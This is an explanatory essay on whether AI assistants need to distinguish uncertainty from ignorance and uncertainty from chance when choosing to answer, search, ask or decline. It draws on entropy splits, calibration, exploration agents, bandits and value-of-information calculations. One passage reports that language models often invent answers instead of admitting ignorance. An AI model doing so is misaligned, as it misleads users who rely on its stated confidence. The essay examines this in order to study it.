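# Whether AI systems can diagnose why they are uncertain and so decide between investigating and answering

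## The decision to answer, look up, ask or decline, and the two kinds of uncertainty

An AI assistant that is unsure of an answer can answer anyway, look the matter up, ask the user a question, think for longer, or decline. Answering risks an error, and every other option uses up time, money or the user's patience. Research on how such systems should choose draws on an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance.

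An assistant might give its best answer a 50% chance of being right on each of three questions. One user asks whether a fair coin will land heads on the next toss. Another asks what year two states signed an obscure treaty, and the assistant has narrowed it down to 1683 or 1684. A third asks when "the game" starts on a day with two games, and the assistant knows that one starts at 3 p.m. and the other at 7 p.m.

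For the coin, the assistant should state the odds, since nobody can do better, even with a web search. For the treaty, it should look up the year rather than ask the user, who plainly does not know it. For the game, it should ask which one the user means, since the user could answer in a word or two and would get little use from even odds on two start times.

Yet the standard measure of uncertainty comes out the same each time. Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the possible answers:

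H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the answers, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one answer is certain, 0.47 bits when one answer has a 90% chance and the other 10%, and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, as with the coin, the treaty and the game.

An assistant that had to answer could ignore the difference, because it would guess and be right half the time on any of the three. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, grant that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to such a system. But they add that a decision-maker can often refuse, delay or try to reduce the uncertainty, and then the source may matter a good deal.

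An agent, here a language model that works in steps by calling tools and exchanging messages with a user, can always look something up or ask the user instead of answering straight away. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who wants a "later" flight. One agent rightly asks what the customer prefers but also asks for a ticket number it could have found in the airline's system, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. The agent that succeeds asks about the preference, then checks eligibility and availability with its tools.

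Li and colleagues also sorted 19,022 events from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, by where the missing information was. It was in the world (such as the state of a booking or a company policy) in 89.1% of cases and with the user in 10.9%. On these tasks, an agent that always asked the user would have gone to the wrong source about nine times in ten. Customer service relies heavily on databases, so the split may be quite different in other work.

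### Where the distinction came from

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that a better-informed person would know. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who perfectly understood the process that produces the answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a guess about whether a coin will land heads or tails with a guess about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

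The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace them to the history of probability, where they distinguished probability as the stable frequency of an event from probability as a degree of belief. Risk analysts then adopted the terms. Hora (1996) applied them to uncertainty in modelling and warned that a clean separation is often impossible.

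A nuclear-waste assessment from the same year separated the two kinds of uncertainty. It covered the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in the United States whose regulator required a safety analysis spanning 10,000 years. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts treated disruptions that might happen to the site over that period as aleatory uncertainty, and their own limited knowledge of many of the model's inputs as epistemic uncertainty.

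Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The boundary between the two therefore depends on the setting, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) repeats for language models.

The distinction spread through deep learning after *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied it to image recognition. The paper defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model, which enough data would remove. When the network labelled the pixels of street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was higher at the edges of objects and for distant objects. Epistemic uncertainty was higher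 for pixels that were hard to interpret, including those of a footpath that the network failed to identify.

Gruber and colleagues observe that "knowledge" for Hora could include expert opinion, extra variables, or a better idea of the right kind of model. In deep learning, its meaning narrowed to the right settings for the model's parameters, and the remedy for ignorance became more training data. An assistant cannot retrain itself in the middle of a conversation, but it can search or ask, which are not quite the remedies Kendall and Gal had in mind.

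The narrower meaning also explains why many papers on language models classify ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings with different answers, as aleatoric uncertainty. The user knows which game "the game" refers to, but no amount of training would give the assistant that knowledge. Even an assistant that knew exactly how often people typing those words mean the afternoon game would still be only 50% sure which one this user meant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses an instruction with several valid readings as its example of aleatoric uncertainty in an agent.

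### Splitting the entropy in two

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from a system that is unsure which of several models of the world is correct. Write Y for the answer and θ for the model. In a neural network, θ is one particular setting of the weights; in a simpler case it can be any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the answers. The system gives each θ a probability, and its overall prediction is the average of what the models predict, weighted by those probabilities. Then

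H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The left-hand side is the total entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the entropy of each model's prediction, averaged over all the models. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it is what remains when there is no doubt about the model. The remaining term is the mutual information between the answer and the model, which is how much learning the correct model would reduce the entropy of the answer on average. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction and grows as they disagree.

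The equation is a classical result of information theory, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes, and it holds exactly. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were applied to it later. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues credit Gal with the slogan "total = aleatoric + epistemic" in 2016, and Gal and co-authors with connecting it to this equation in 2017.

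For the coin there is only one model to consider, the one on which heads and tails each have probability ½. Its prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. The average over a single model is that same 1 bit, so

1 = 1 + 0

and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

For the treaty, take two equally likely hypotheses: the states signed it in 1683, or they signed it in 1684. Under the first hypothesis the answer "1683" has probability 1, and the entropy is 0. Under the second the answer "1684" has probability 1, and the entropy is again 0. The average is therefore 0. But the overall prediction gives each year ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and its entropy is 1 bit. So

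1 = 0 + 1

and all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Many cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a coin of completely unknown bias also has a 50% predicted chance of heads, because the average over all possible biases is one half. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected entropy once the bias is fixed is about 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits for the mutual information. By this measure, most of the uncertainty about the next toss comes from chance, even for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

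Mutual information is symmetric, so those 0.28 bits are also the average amount of information a single toss would give about the coin's bias. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses mutual information to decide which data to collect next. In one test, a network had 750 training points in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. The epistemic term was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would be most informative. Total entropy failed to pick out those gaps.

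For the question about "the game", every candidate model has the correct start times but assigns equal probability to 3 p.m. and 7 p.m., because the question does not specify which game the user means. The expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, as for the coin. The standard split therefore separates the treaty question from the other two, but it does not distinguish the coin question, where the system should state the odds, from the game question, where it should ask the user.

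Li and colleagues get at the ambiguity by averaging over possible readings of the user's request instead of over models. In their version the mutual information between the agent's next action and the reading measures ambiguity, and they treat whatever entropy remains under a fixed reading as a sign of missing facts. (They call the mutual information aleatoric and the remainder epistemic, which reverses the usual labels, so a reader has to check what each paper is averaging over.) On the three questions here, that version picks out the game but lumps the coin with the treaty, since both keep their full 1 bit when the reading is fixed. Telling all three apart takes both calculations:

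| Question | Total entropy | Reduction from learning the correct model | Reduction from learning what the user means | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | State the odds |
| Treaty | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Look it up |
| "The game" | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Ask which game |

The split needs a range of candidate models with a probability for each, but companies normally deploy a language model with one fixed set of weights. Lin and colleagues point out that a single model has no others to disagree with, so the mutual information is zero and the formula attributes all uncertainty to chance, even uncertainty that comes from ignorance. A model that put 50% on each year for the treaty would get the same result as it does for the coin. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as training several variants of a model or prompting one model repeatedly, and how well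 the split works in practice depends on how good those substitutes are.

### Calibration

We have not yet asked whether the assistant's 50% is accurate. The usual test for such figures is calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions, 100 of them at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. If 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are right, the assistant is calibrated. If instead only 75 in the first group are right, it is overconfident there by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average of the groups' gaps weighted by group size, which here is 7.5 points.

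A system can be calibrated without showing which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. The calibrated assistant described earlier got 150 of its 200 answers right. If it had put 75% on every one of them, it would still have been calibrated, but its figures would have been no help in choosing which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that always reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. They say it lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

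Calibration does not reveal the source of an uncertainty either. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about fair coins, 1,000 about treaties and 1,000 about ambiguous games, all at 50% confidence, and gets 500 right in each group. It is perfectly calibrated on every group, but its confidence is the same whatever the source of the uncertainty. Second-order calibration is a separate and stronger property, which requires a system to also be right, on average, about how far its probabilities may be off.

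### The claim and three positions on it

The claim is that a system cannot manage its own ignorance without telling epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A system that chose well between answering, searching, asking and declining without identifying the source of its uncertainty would be a counterexample, even if identifying it helped other systems.

Those who accept the claim reason that ambiguity calls for a question to the user and missing knowledge calls for a search. Lin and colleagues argue that a method that combines the two into one number therefore cannot by itself identify the right response. One rival position is that the system should start from the decision it faces and estimate how much better it would do after a further observation, whatever kind of uncertainty that observation removes. This draws on the decision theory that Bickford Smith and colleagues favour over the two-way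 split. Another rival position is that one well-calibrated confidence figure is enough. It can draw some support from Yona and colleagues, who treat a model's awareness of its own uncertainty as the control layer that governs when an agent searches, though they are mainly concerned with factual questions that have a clear answer.

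## The case that a system must tell the two kinds apart

The coin and the treaty, with their equal probabilities and different best responses, already contain the main argument for this view. It has four steps:

1. A rule that sees only the probabilities of the answers has to respond in the same way whenever those probabilities are the same.
2. Chance and ignorance can produce the same probabilities.
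3. The best response to chance can differ from the best response to ignorance.
4. Therefore no rule that sees only the probabilities can give the best response every time.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each search deducts 0.1 points. On the treaty question, searching earns 0.9 points and guessing earns 0.5 on average. On the coin question, searching earns 0.4 on average and guessing earns 0.5. An assistant that always searches when it is 50% sure therefore loses an average of 0.1 points on each coin question, and one that never searches at 50% loses 0.4 on each treaty question. Searching at random half the time loses 0.05 on the coin and 0.2 on the treaty.

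Any measure computed from the probabilities alone gives both questions the same score, so replacing entropy with another measure of spread would not help.

The argument applies only when a search is possible and worth the effort. If no record of the treaty survived, the assistant should state the odds, as it would for the coin. The argument also does not apply to a rule that uses more than the probabilities. An assistant that skips the search because it reads the word "coin" avoids the problem, though a supporter of the view can fairly reply that it does so by working out where the uncertainty came from.

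### Agents that chase noise

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, encountered a version of this problem in the early 1990s. Rewards are rare in many tasks. For example, an agent in a maze may receive none until it finds the exit. One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for each observation that its model of the environment predicted badly. This bonus should fade in familiar places as the model improves, which pushes the agent towards places it has not seen.

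An agent that earns a bonus for surprise can get stuck indefinitely in front of a television showing random static, because each frame is a surprise and no amount of watching makes the next one predictable. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces both the surprise bonus and the discovery of this "noisy TV" problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Later agents were designed to ignore anything they could not affect, but in 2018 researchers defeated one of these designs by giving the agent a remote control, so that its own actions set off the noise.

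The mathematics shows why the bonus never runs out. If the bonus is the agent's average surprise, measured in bits, then

average surprise = entropy of the outcome + error in the agent's model

Experience can shrink the second term to zero but doesn't change the first. As Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, the bonus therefore converges to the entropy of the outcome. The agent would receive about 1 bit for a fact like the year of the treaty and then nothing once it knew the answer, but it would keep receiving 1 bit for every toss of a fair coin. Jarrett and colleagues compare the coin tosses to lost bets on a hidden die. The player could not have predicted a loss, but would learn nothing about how the game works from further bets.

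Mavor-Parker and colleagues had their agent predict how noisy each observation would be and subtract that estimate from its exploration bonus. In small grid worlds with a noisy TV, their agent kept exploring, while an agent rewarded for raw prediction error did not. However, the agent needs time to learn to estimate the noise.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward the agent for improving its predictions. Their method, learning-progress monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The bonus is this predicted old error minus the actual new error. It is about zero for static and for anything the agent has already mastered, because training barely changes the error on either. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou, An and Du prove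 that the bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information.

They compared the two remedies on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Their bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and favoured the random pairs along the way. They also tested the new agent in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. It reached 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when one action triggered random pictures, the best result in each case. Another method did best in the maze without noise, reaching 1,276.

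The results for learning-progress monitoring were less favorable in MountainCar, a test in which an agent drives a car in a valley. Without noise, it covered 76.5% of the possible states, less than four of the six other methods. With noise, it covered 67.0%, more than any other method, and one of the others fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. The second-best method with noise, at 61.0%, rewarded disagreement among several models, which resembles the epistemic term in the entropy split. The gap between these two could be luck, because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

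An agent that responds to total surprise does go badly wrong, as the view predicts. But learning-progress monitoring never estimates how much of an error is noise. Hou and colleagues consider separating the two kinds of uncertainty extremely challenging, so they check whether predictions improve instead. An assistant could not easily use this method, because it has to decide whether to search before it sees the results.

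### Drift and noise

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies agents that already track their own ignorance. It uses a bandit problem, in which a player must divide pulls between slot machines that seem good and machines that might turn out better. Each machine has a hidden average payoff that drifts at random from round to round, and each pull shows that payoff plus random noise. Piray calls the variance of each round's drift (v) the volatility and the variance of the noise (s) the stochasticity.

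More drift and more noise both leave the player less sure of a machine's current payoff. Write Q for the variance of the player's belief about that payoff just before a pull. The pull then removes

Q² / (Q + s)

of that variance. Take one machine with v = 4 and s = 3, and another with v = 1 and s = 30. If the player pulls either machine every round, Q settles at 6. But a pull removes 4 of the 6 on the first machine and only 1 of the 6 on the second. The first machine changes quickly and gives clear readings; the second changes slowly and gives poor ones.

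Two standard methods cannot detect that difference. Upper confidence bound, or UCB, adds a bonus to each machine's estimated payoff in proportion to the spread of the player's belief. Thompson sampling draws a random payoff for each machine from that belief and picks the machine with the highest draw. Both use only the estimate and its spread, so if the two machines had the same estimated payoff, both methods would treat them alike.

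To find the right bonus, Piray considers the smallest fixed salary the player would accept to give up a machine for good. This salary equals the machine's estimated payoff plus the bonus for what the player might learn. Piray proves that, for a given current uncertainty, more noise never raises the bonus and more drift never lowers it.

Noise never makes a machine worth more, because a player with a clear machine can add random noise to its readings and then copy any strategy open to a player with a noisier one. Drift does raise a machine's value, because it widens the range of what the next pull might reveal, and the player can stay if the news is good and leave if it is bad. Drift also keeps creating new uncertainty for later pulls to resolve.

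In simulations, Piray compared a method that follows both rules with the standard methods. The figures below show average regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible choices, over 1,000 runs with four machines.

| Method | Drift and noise both vary | Mainly noise varies | Mainly drift varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
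| UCB, usual setting | 47.4 | 100.1 | 139.5 |
| UCB, best of four settings | 41.4 | 78.6 | 104.7 |
| Piray's method | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

Where the machines differed mainly in noise, both standard methods did worse than a player who ignored uncertainty, and they kept returning to the noisiest machines. Tuning UCB separately for each setting closed most of the gap, and it stayed clearly behind only in the noise column. A designer who knows the environment in advance can therefore tune UCB to make up for much of what it misses, but an agent that moves between environments can't rely on that tuning.

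Those figures are for an agent that already knows each machine's drift and noise. Normally an agent has to infer both from the rewards, which it can do because drift carries over from one round to the next and noise does not. Piray also simulated agents that could infer only one. An agent that could not infer noise mistook it for drift, so its exploration bonus rose as the rewards got noisier and exploring taught it less. An agent that could not infer drift mistook it for noise, so its bonus fell for machines that were changing quickly. These clean reversals appear when the agents' current uncertainty is held fixed. In free play, that uncertainty also varies and affects how much they explore.

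The same comparison governs how fast an agent should learn. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) holds that the right learning rate depends on volatility relative to stochasticity. People also seem to be sensitive to the difference. In two experiments with 1,001 and 747 participants, *Nonlinear modulation of human exploration by distinct sources of uncertainty* found that the relationship between uncertainty and exploration was more complex than a steady rise.

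### Whether one distribution can represent ignorance

A more radical version of the view holds that ordinary probability is the wrong tool. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52, but an unknown deck might lack that card, contain it twice, or include jokers. They argue that a system that must still give the ace a probability treats a lack of knowledge as if it were a weak belief.

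They also object to the prior, the distribution a Bayesian system must have before it sees any data. Supposedly neutral priors depend on how one describes the problem. For example, a flat distribution over the side length of a cube is not flat over its volume. Their own example is the Jeffreys prior, an odd choice because Harold Jeffreys designed it to avoid this dependence. Probabilities also have to add up to 1, so a system cannot withhold belief from one outcome without giving it to the others.

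*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) makes a related argument from statistics, that any method whose beliefs add up in this way will tend to give high probability to some false hypotheses. Dropping the requirement that beliefs add up is not enough by itself, because a method must also meet a condition the paper calls validity.

Manchingal and colleagues propose what they call second-order measures. One is the credal set, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The chance of heads is exactly ½ for a coin known to be fair, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 for a coin the system has no information about. The width of that range measures the system's ignorance. Another is the random set, which can give probability to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) illustrates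 this with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are hidden from view. If the die is fair, the pair "1 or 2" gets ⅓, and the chance of a 1 alone is somewhere between 0 and ⅓.

Bayesians reply that a distribution over hypotheses already tells the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Consider two coins of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. One has never been tossed, and the other has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the variance of the system's belief about the bias is 0.083 for the first coin and 0.0024 for the second. Ten heads in a row would raise the predicted chance of another head to 92% for the first coin and only 54% for the second. Joint predictions about several tosses would also differ between the coins. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) uses the variance of an agent's belief to measure its epistemic uncertainty.

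Manchingal and colleagues concede that hierarchical Bayesian models, which put priors over priors, can represent epistemic uncertainty, but object that these models require a great deal of computation in large problems. The remaining objection in principle is to the prior. A flat distribution over the coin's bias implies a 25% chance that the bias is below ¼, and someone who knows nothing about the bias has no grounds for that figure.

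Giving up the figure creates problems, however. Gelman (2011), in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again*, published a reader's letter about one example. A boxer and a wrestler fight, and nobody has any idea who will win, so the boxer's chance is anything from 0 to 1. Someone also tosses a fair coin. News then arrives that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. The chance of heads now equals the boxer's chance, so a true report has changed it from 50% to anything from 0 to 1. The reader doubted that the calculation had to give this result, but the difficulty is general. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, found that under two of the rules for updating such sets of probabilities, a system without prior information cannot learn from data, however informative the data are. An assistant that started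 from complete ignorance and followed either rule would learn nothing from a search.

In practice, systems of this kind learn from training data and produce much narrower sets. Manchingal and colleagues compared four of them with four Bayesian and ensemble methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their systems were generally better at spotting unfamiliar images and combined high accuracy with low calibration error. This is evidence that these particular designs can outperform rivals that only approximate Bayesian reasoning. It does not settle whether ignorance needs a new kind of mathematics, and spotting an unfamiliar photograph is a different task from deciding whether to look something up. Manchingal and colleagues also leave open whether their methods will scale to the largest models.

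The dispute matters less for an assistant than it might seem, because both camps keep more than a single set of answer probabilities and can tell the fair coin from the unknown one. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* treats credal sets and Bayesian inference as complementary ways of handling an unknown environment, alongside calibrating a fixed predictor. Which one suits a system depends on its goal and what it already knows.

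### The wider case for metacognition

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, is the weak point of current AI. It distinguishes strategies for solving a problem, such as a rule of thumb or a formal calculation, from strategies for managing those strategies. The managing strategies get the inputs that a problem-solving strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and check that the result makes sense.

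Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. A low confidence figure alone might have made her careful, but to know whom to ask, she had to recognise what kind of knowledge she lacked and who was likely to have it. They say that language models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and struggle to judge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They also note that existing tests of metacognition have focused on how well confidence is calibrated, which they regard as a narrower and more tractable problem.

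One suggestion from Johnson and colleagues is to train a model first to recognise when humility is called for, and then to act on it. Another is to reward the model only when both its choice of strategy and its answer are right. Their article is an opinion piece that argues for these ideas mostly by analogy with human wisdom. It supports diagnosing uncertainty in a broad sense more than it supports separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It traces hard problems to several causes, including values that are hard to compare, situations far outside past experience and calculations too long to carry out. One of its engineering proposals has a system pause and seek outside verification when its confidence drops below a calibrated threshold, which requires only a single confidence score.

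### How much the argument proves

The four steps prove that a system needs to know something besides the probabilities of the answers, but not that it needs to know how much of its uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric. The same argument works against a rule that uses only those two amounts, since the standard split gives identical results for the coin and "the game".

A supporter can account for the game by adding ambiguity as a third category. But the two slot machines with v = 4 and v = 1 pose a problem even within the epistemic category. The player is equally ignorant of their current payoffs, yet a pull removes four times as much variance for one machine as for the other. UCB goes wrong there even though it tracks the player's ignorance and excludes the noise in the next reading.

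Investigation can also help when uncertainty is aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, advises collecting more examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each example when aleatoric uncertainty does. For example, if patients with the same symptoms have different illnesses, a doctor may learn little from seeing more such patients but a good deal from ordering a blood test. For agents, Lin and colleagues identify at least three other sources of uncertainty that don't fit neatly into either the epistemic or the aleatoric category. They also warn that when several agents agree, their shared training may have led them all to the same mistake.

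Even two questions about treaties can call for different responses, if a free web search would answer one and the answer to the other is in an archive that charges for copies. A longer list of sources of uncertainty would not help a system tell these questions apart, because both uncertainties have the same source and differ only in the price of removing them.

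## The case that the value of looking matters, and the kind of uncertainty does not

Searching is a bad idea when its drawbacks outweigh any benefit it could bring, whatever the source of the uncertainty. On the main alternative view to the two-way split, which starts from this point, an assistant can compare its options by their expected benefits and drawbacks without asking whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance.

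### What an observation is worth

The calculation comes from decision theory. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out in 1961 for statistical samples, and Ronald Howard applied the same idea to other decisions in 1966. The value of an observation is

E[max E(U | a, z)] − max E(U | a) − c

Here a is an action, such as giving a particular answer or declining, and U is the payoff. The result of the observation is z, and its cost is c. Each maximum is over the possible actions. The middle term is the expected payoff of the system's best action now. The first term is the expected payoff of its best action after seeing z, averaged over the possible results.

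Before subtracting the resources it uses, the value of looking is never negative for a system that updates its beliefs correctly, because the system can always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway.

We can score the coin, the treaty and "the game" again under a harsher rule than in the last section. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 0. A lookup loses 0.1 points and a question to the user loses 0.2. A guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on all three questions, the same as declining.

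Looking up the year of the treaty lets the assistant earn 1, so the lookup is worth 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. Searching for the result of a future coin toss leaves the best expected payoff at 0, because no web page reports the result yet, so the search is worth 0 − 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Asking which game the user means lets the assistant earn 1, so the question is worth 1 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

| Question | Value of a lookup | Value of asking the user | Best choice |
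|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | −0.1 | −0.2 | State the odds or decline |
| Treaty | 0.9 | −0.2 | Look it up |
| "The game" | −0.1 | 0.8 | Ask which game |

These are the right choices, and the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of uncertainty. It also works for the two treaties from the end of the last section. If the only record of one treaty is in an archive that charges 1.2 points for a copy, the lookup is worth −0.2 and the assistant should skip it. The same calculation covers unreliable sources. A website that gives the right year 80% of the time would raise the expected payoff from 0 to 0.6, so consulting it is worth 0.5 after subtracting 0.1 for the lookup. If the website were right less than 55% of the time, it would not be worth consulting.

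The value of a lookup depends on the stakes as well as on the points deducted for looking. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the year is 1683. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and a lookup that settles the matter deducts 0.1. Answering without looking earns 0.8 on average, so the lookup is worth 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1. If a wrong answer lost 10 points, answering would earn −0.1 on average. The assistant would do better to decline and score 0, and the lookup would be worth 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. The assistant's beliefs are the same in both cases, with 0.47 bits of entropy, all of it epistemic, but the lookup is worth nine times as much in the second.

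Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its lowest-priced rival will bid. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and the rival's bid anything from $0 to $2 million, the company should bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost beforehand would raise that expected profit by only about $10,000, while learning the rival's bid would raise it by about $281,000. Both uncertainties are gaps in the company's knowledge, so labeling them "epistemic" would not help it decide which one to pay to resolve.

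### A boundary that moves

Supporters of the value-based view also object to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A coin toss is the textbook example of chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. The uncertainty is aleatoric in a model that leaves out the physics and epistemic in one that includes it.

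According to *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, writing about engineering, concluded that labelling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic is ultimately the modeller's choice, and that the label mainly tells others which uncertainties the modeller means to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues apply this argument to chatbots. At any point in a conversation, the words so far leave some uncertainty that nothing in them can remove, so it looks aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask a follow-up question, so it also looks epistemic. The uncertainty might become aleatoric when the chatbot decides to stop asking, and epistemic again if the chatbot then generates another question.

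Many papers call the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question aleatoric, which they usually define as irreducible, yet the user can often remove it with one word. Kirchhof and colleagues mention a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and could resolve the ambiguity by naming a country. They cite a 2020 study by Min and colleagues, which found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

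Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find this conflict in a 2024 method by Hou, Liu and co-authors for detecting ambiguous questions. The method measures how much the entropy of a model's answers falls when someone adds a clarification to the question. Its developers call that fall aleatoric uncertainty but suggest reducing it by asking the user. A defender could reply that "irreducible" always meant irreducible by further training, which is a fair reading of the older papers but makes the term a poor guide for an assistant already in use.

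Some uncertainty can be resolved without new information. An assistant might initially put 50% on whether 3,599 is a prime number, but a little arithmetic shows that it is 59 × 61. If the extra thinking carries a penalty of 0.05 points, it is worth 0.95. This uncertainty is hard to place in the standard split, which is based on what a better-informed system would know and assumes that the system has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

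Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would keep the word "epistemic" but widen it to cover any uncertainty that an experiment could reduce. An experiment can be a question to the user, a retrieved document, a differently worded prompt or a new set of worked examples. For a question x and some extra context C, the reducible part is

H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C)]

which is how far the entropy of the answer falls, on average, once the model has the context. With the user's clarification or a search result as C, this gives the same figures for the coin, the treaty and "the game" as the two calculations in the first section. Whatever no available experiment can remove is "effectively" aleatoric, and it may shrink when someone gives the system a new tool.

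### Definitions that conflict and estimates that move together

Researchers who agree on what epistemic uncertainty means can still disagree about how much of it a system has. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a system that must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that gives "yes" a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. The treaty question has the same form. The two models disagree completely, so epistemic uncertainty, as measured by mutual information, is at its maximum.

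But Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the set of possible models shrinks. In the treaty case, only two of infinitely many models remain, so epistemic uncertainty is close to zero by their principle. It would be highest if every probability from 0 to 1 were still possible, as with the coin of unknown bias, but the mutual information for that coin is only 0.28 bits. Mutual information and their principle therefore rank the treaty and the coin in opposite orders. A third approach measures how far a question is from the training data, so it can't be applied to either case without knowing what the data were.

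Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. When someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however many points they collect. One school counts this error as aleatoric because more data will not remove it while the model remains a straight line. Another counts it as epistemic because switching to a curve would remove it.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, who used the entropy split to produce both estimates for the same inputs. The two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.999, where 1 means they put the inputs in the same order. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a companion piece in ICLR Blogposts, adds that this held for all twelve methods in the comparison. The two kinds of estimate were about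 equally good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task, and at predicting where human labellers would disagree, which is supposed to be an aleatoric one.

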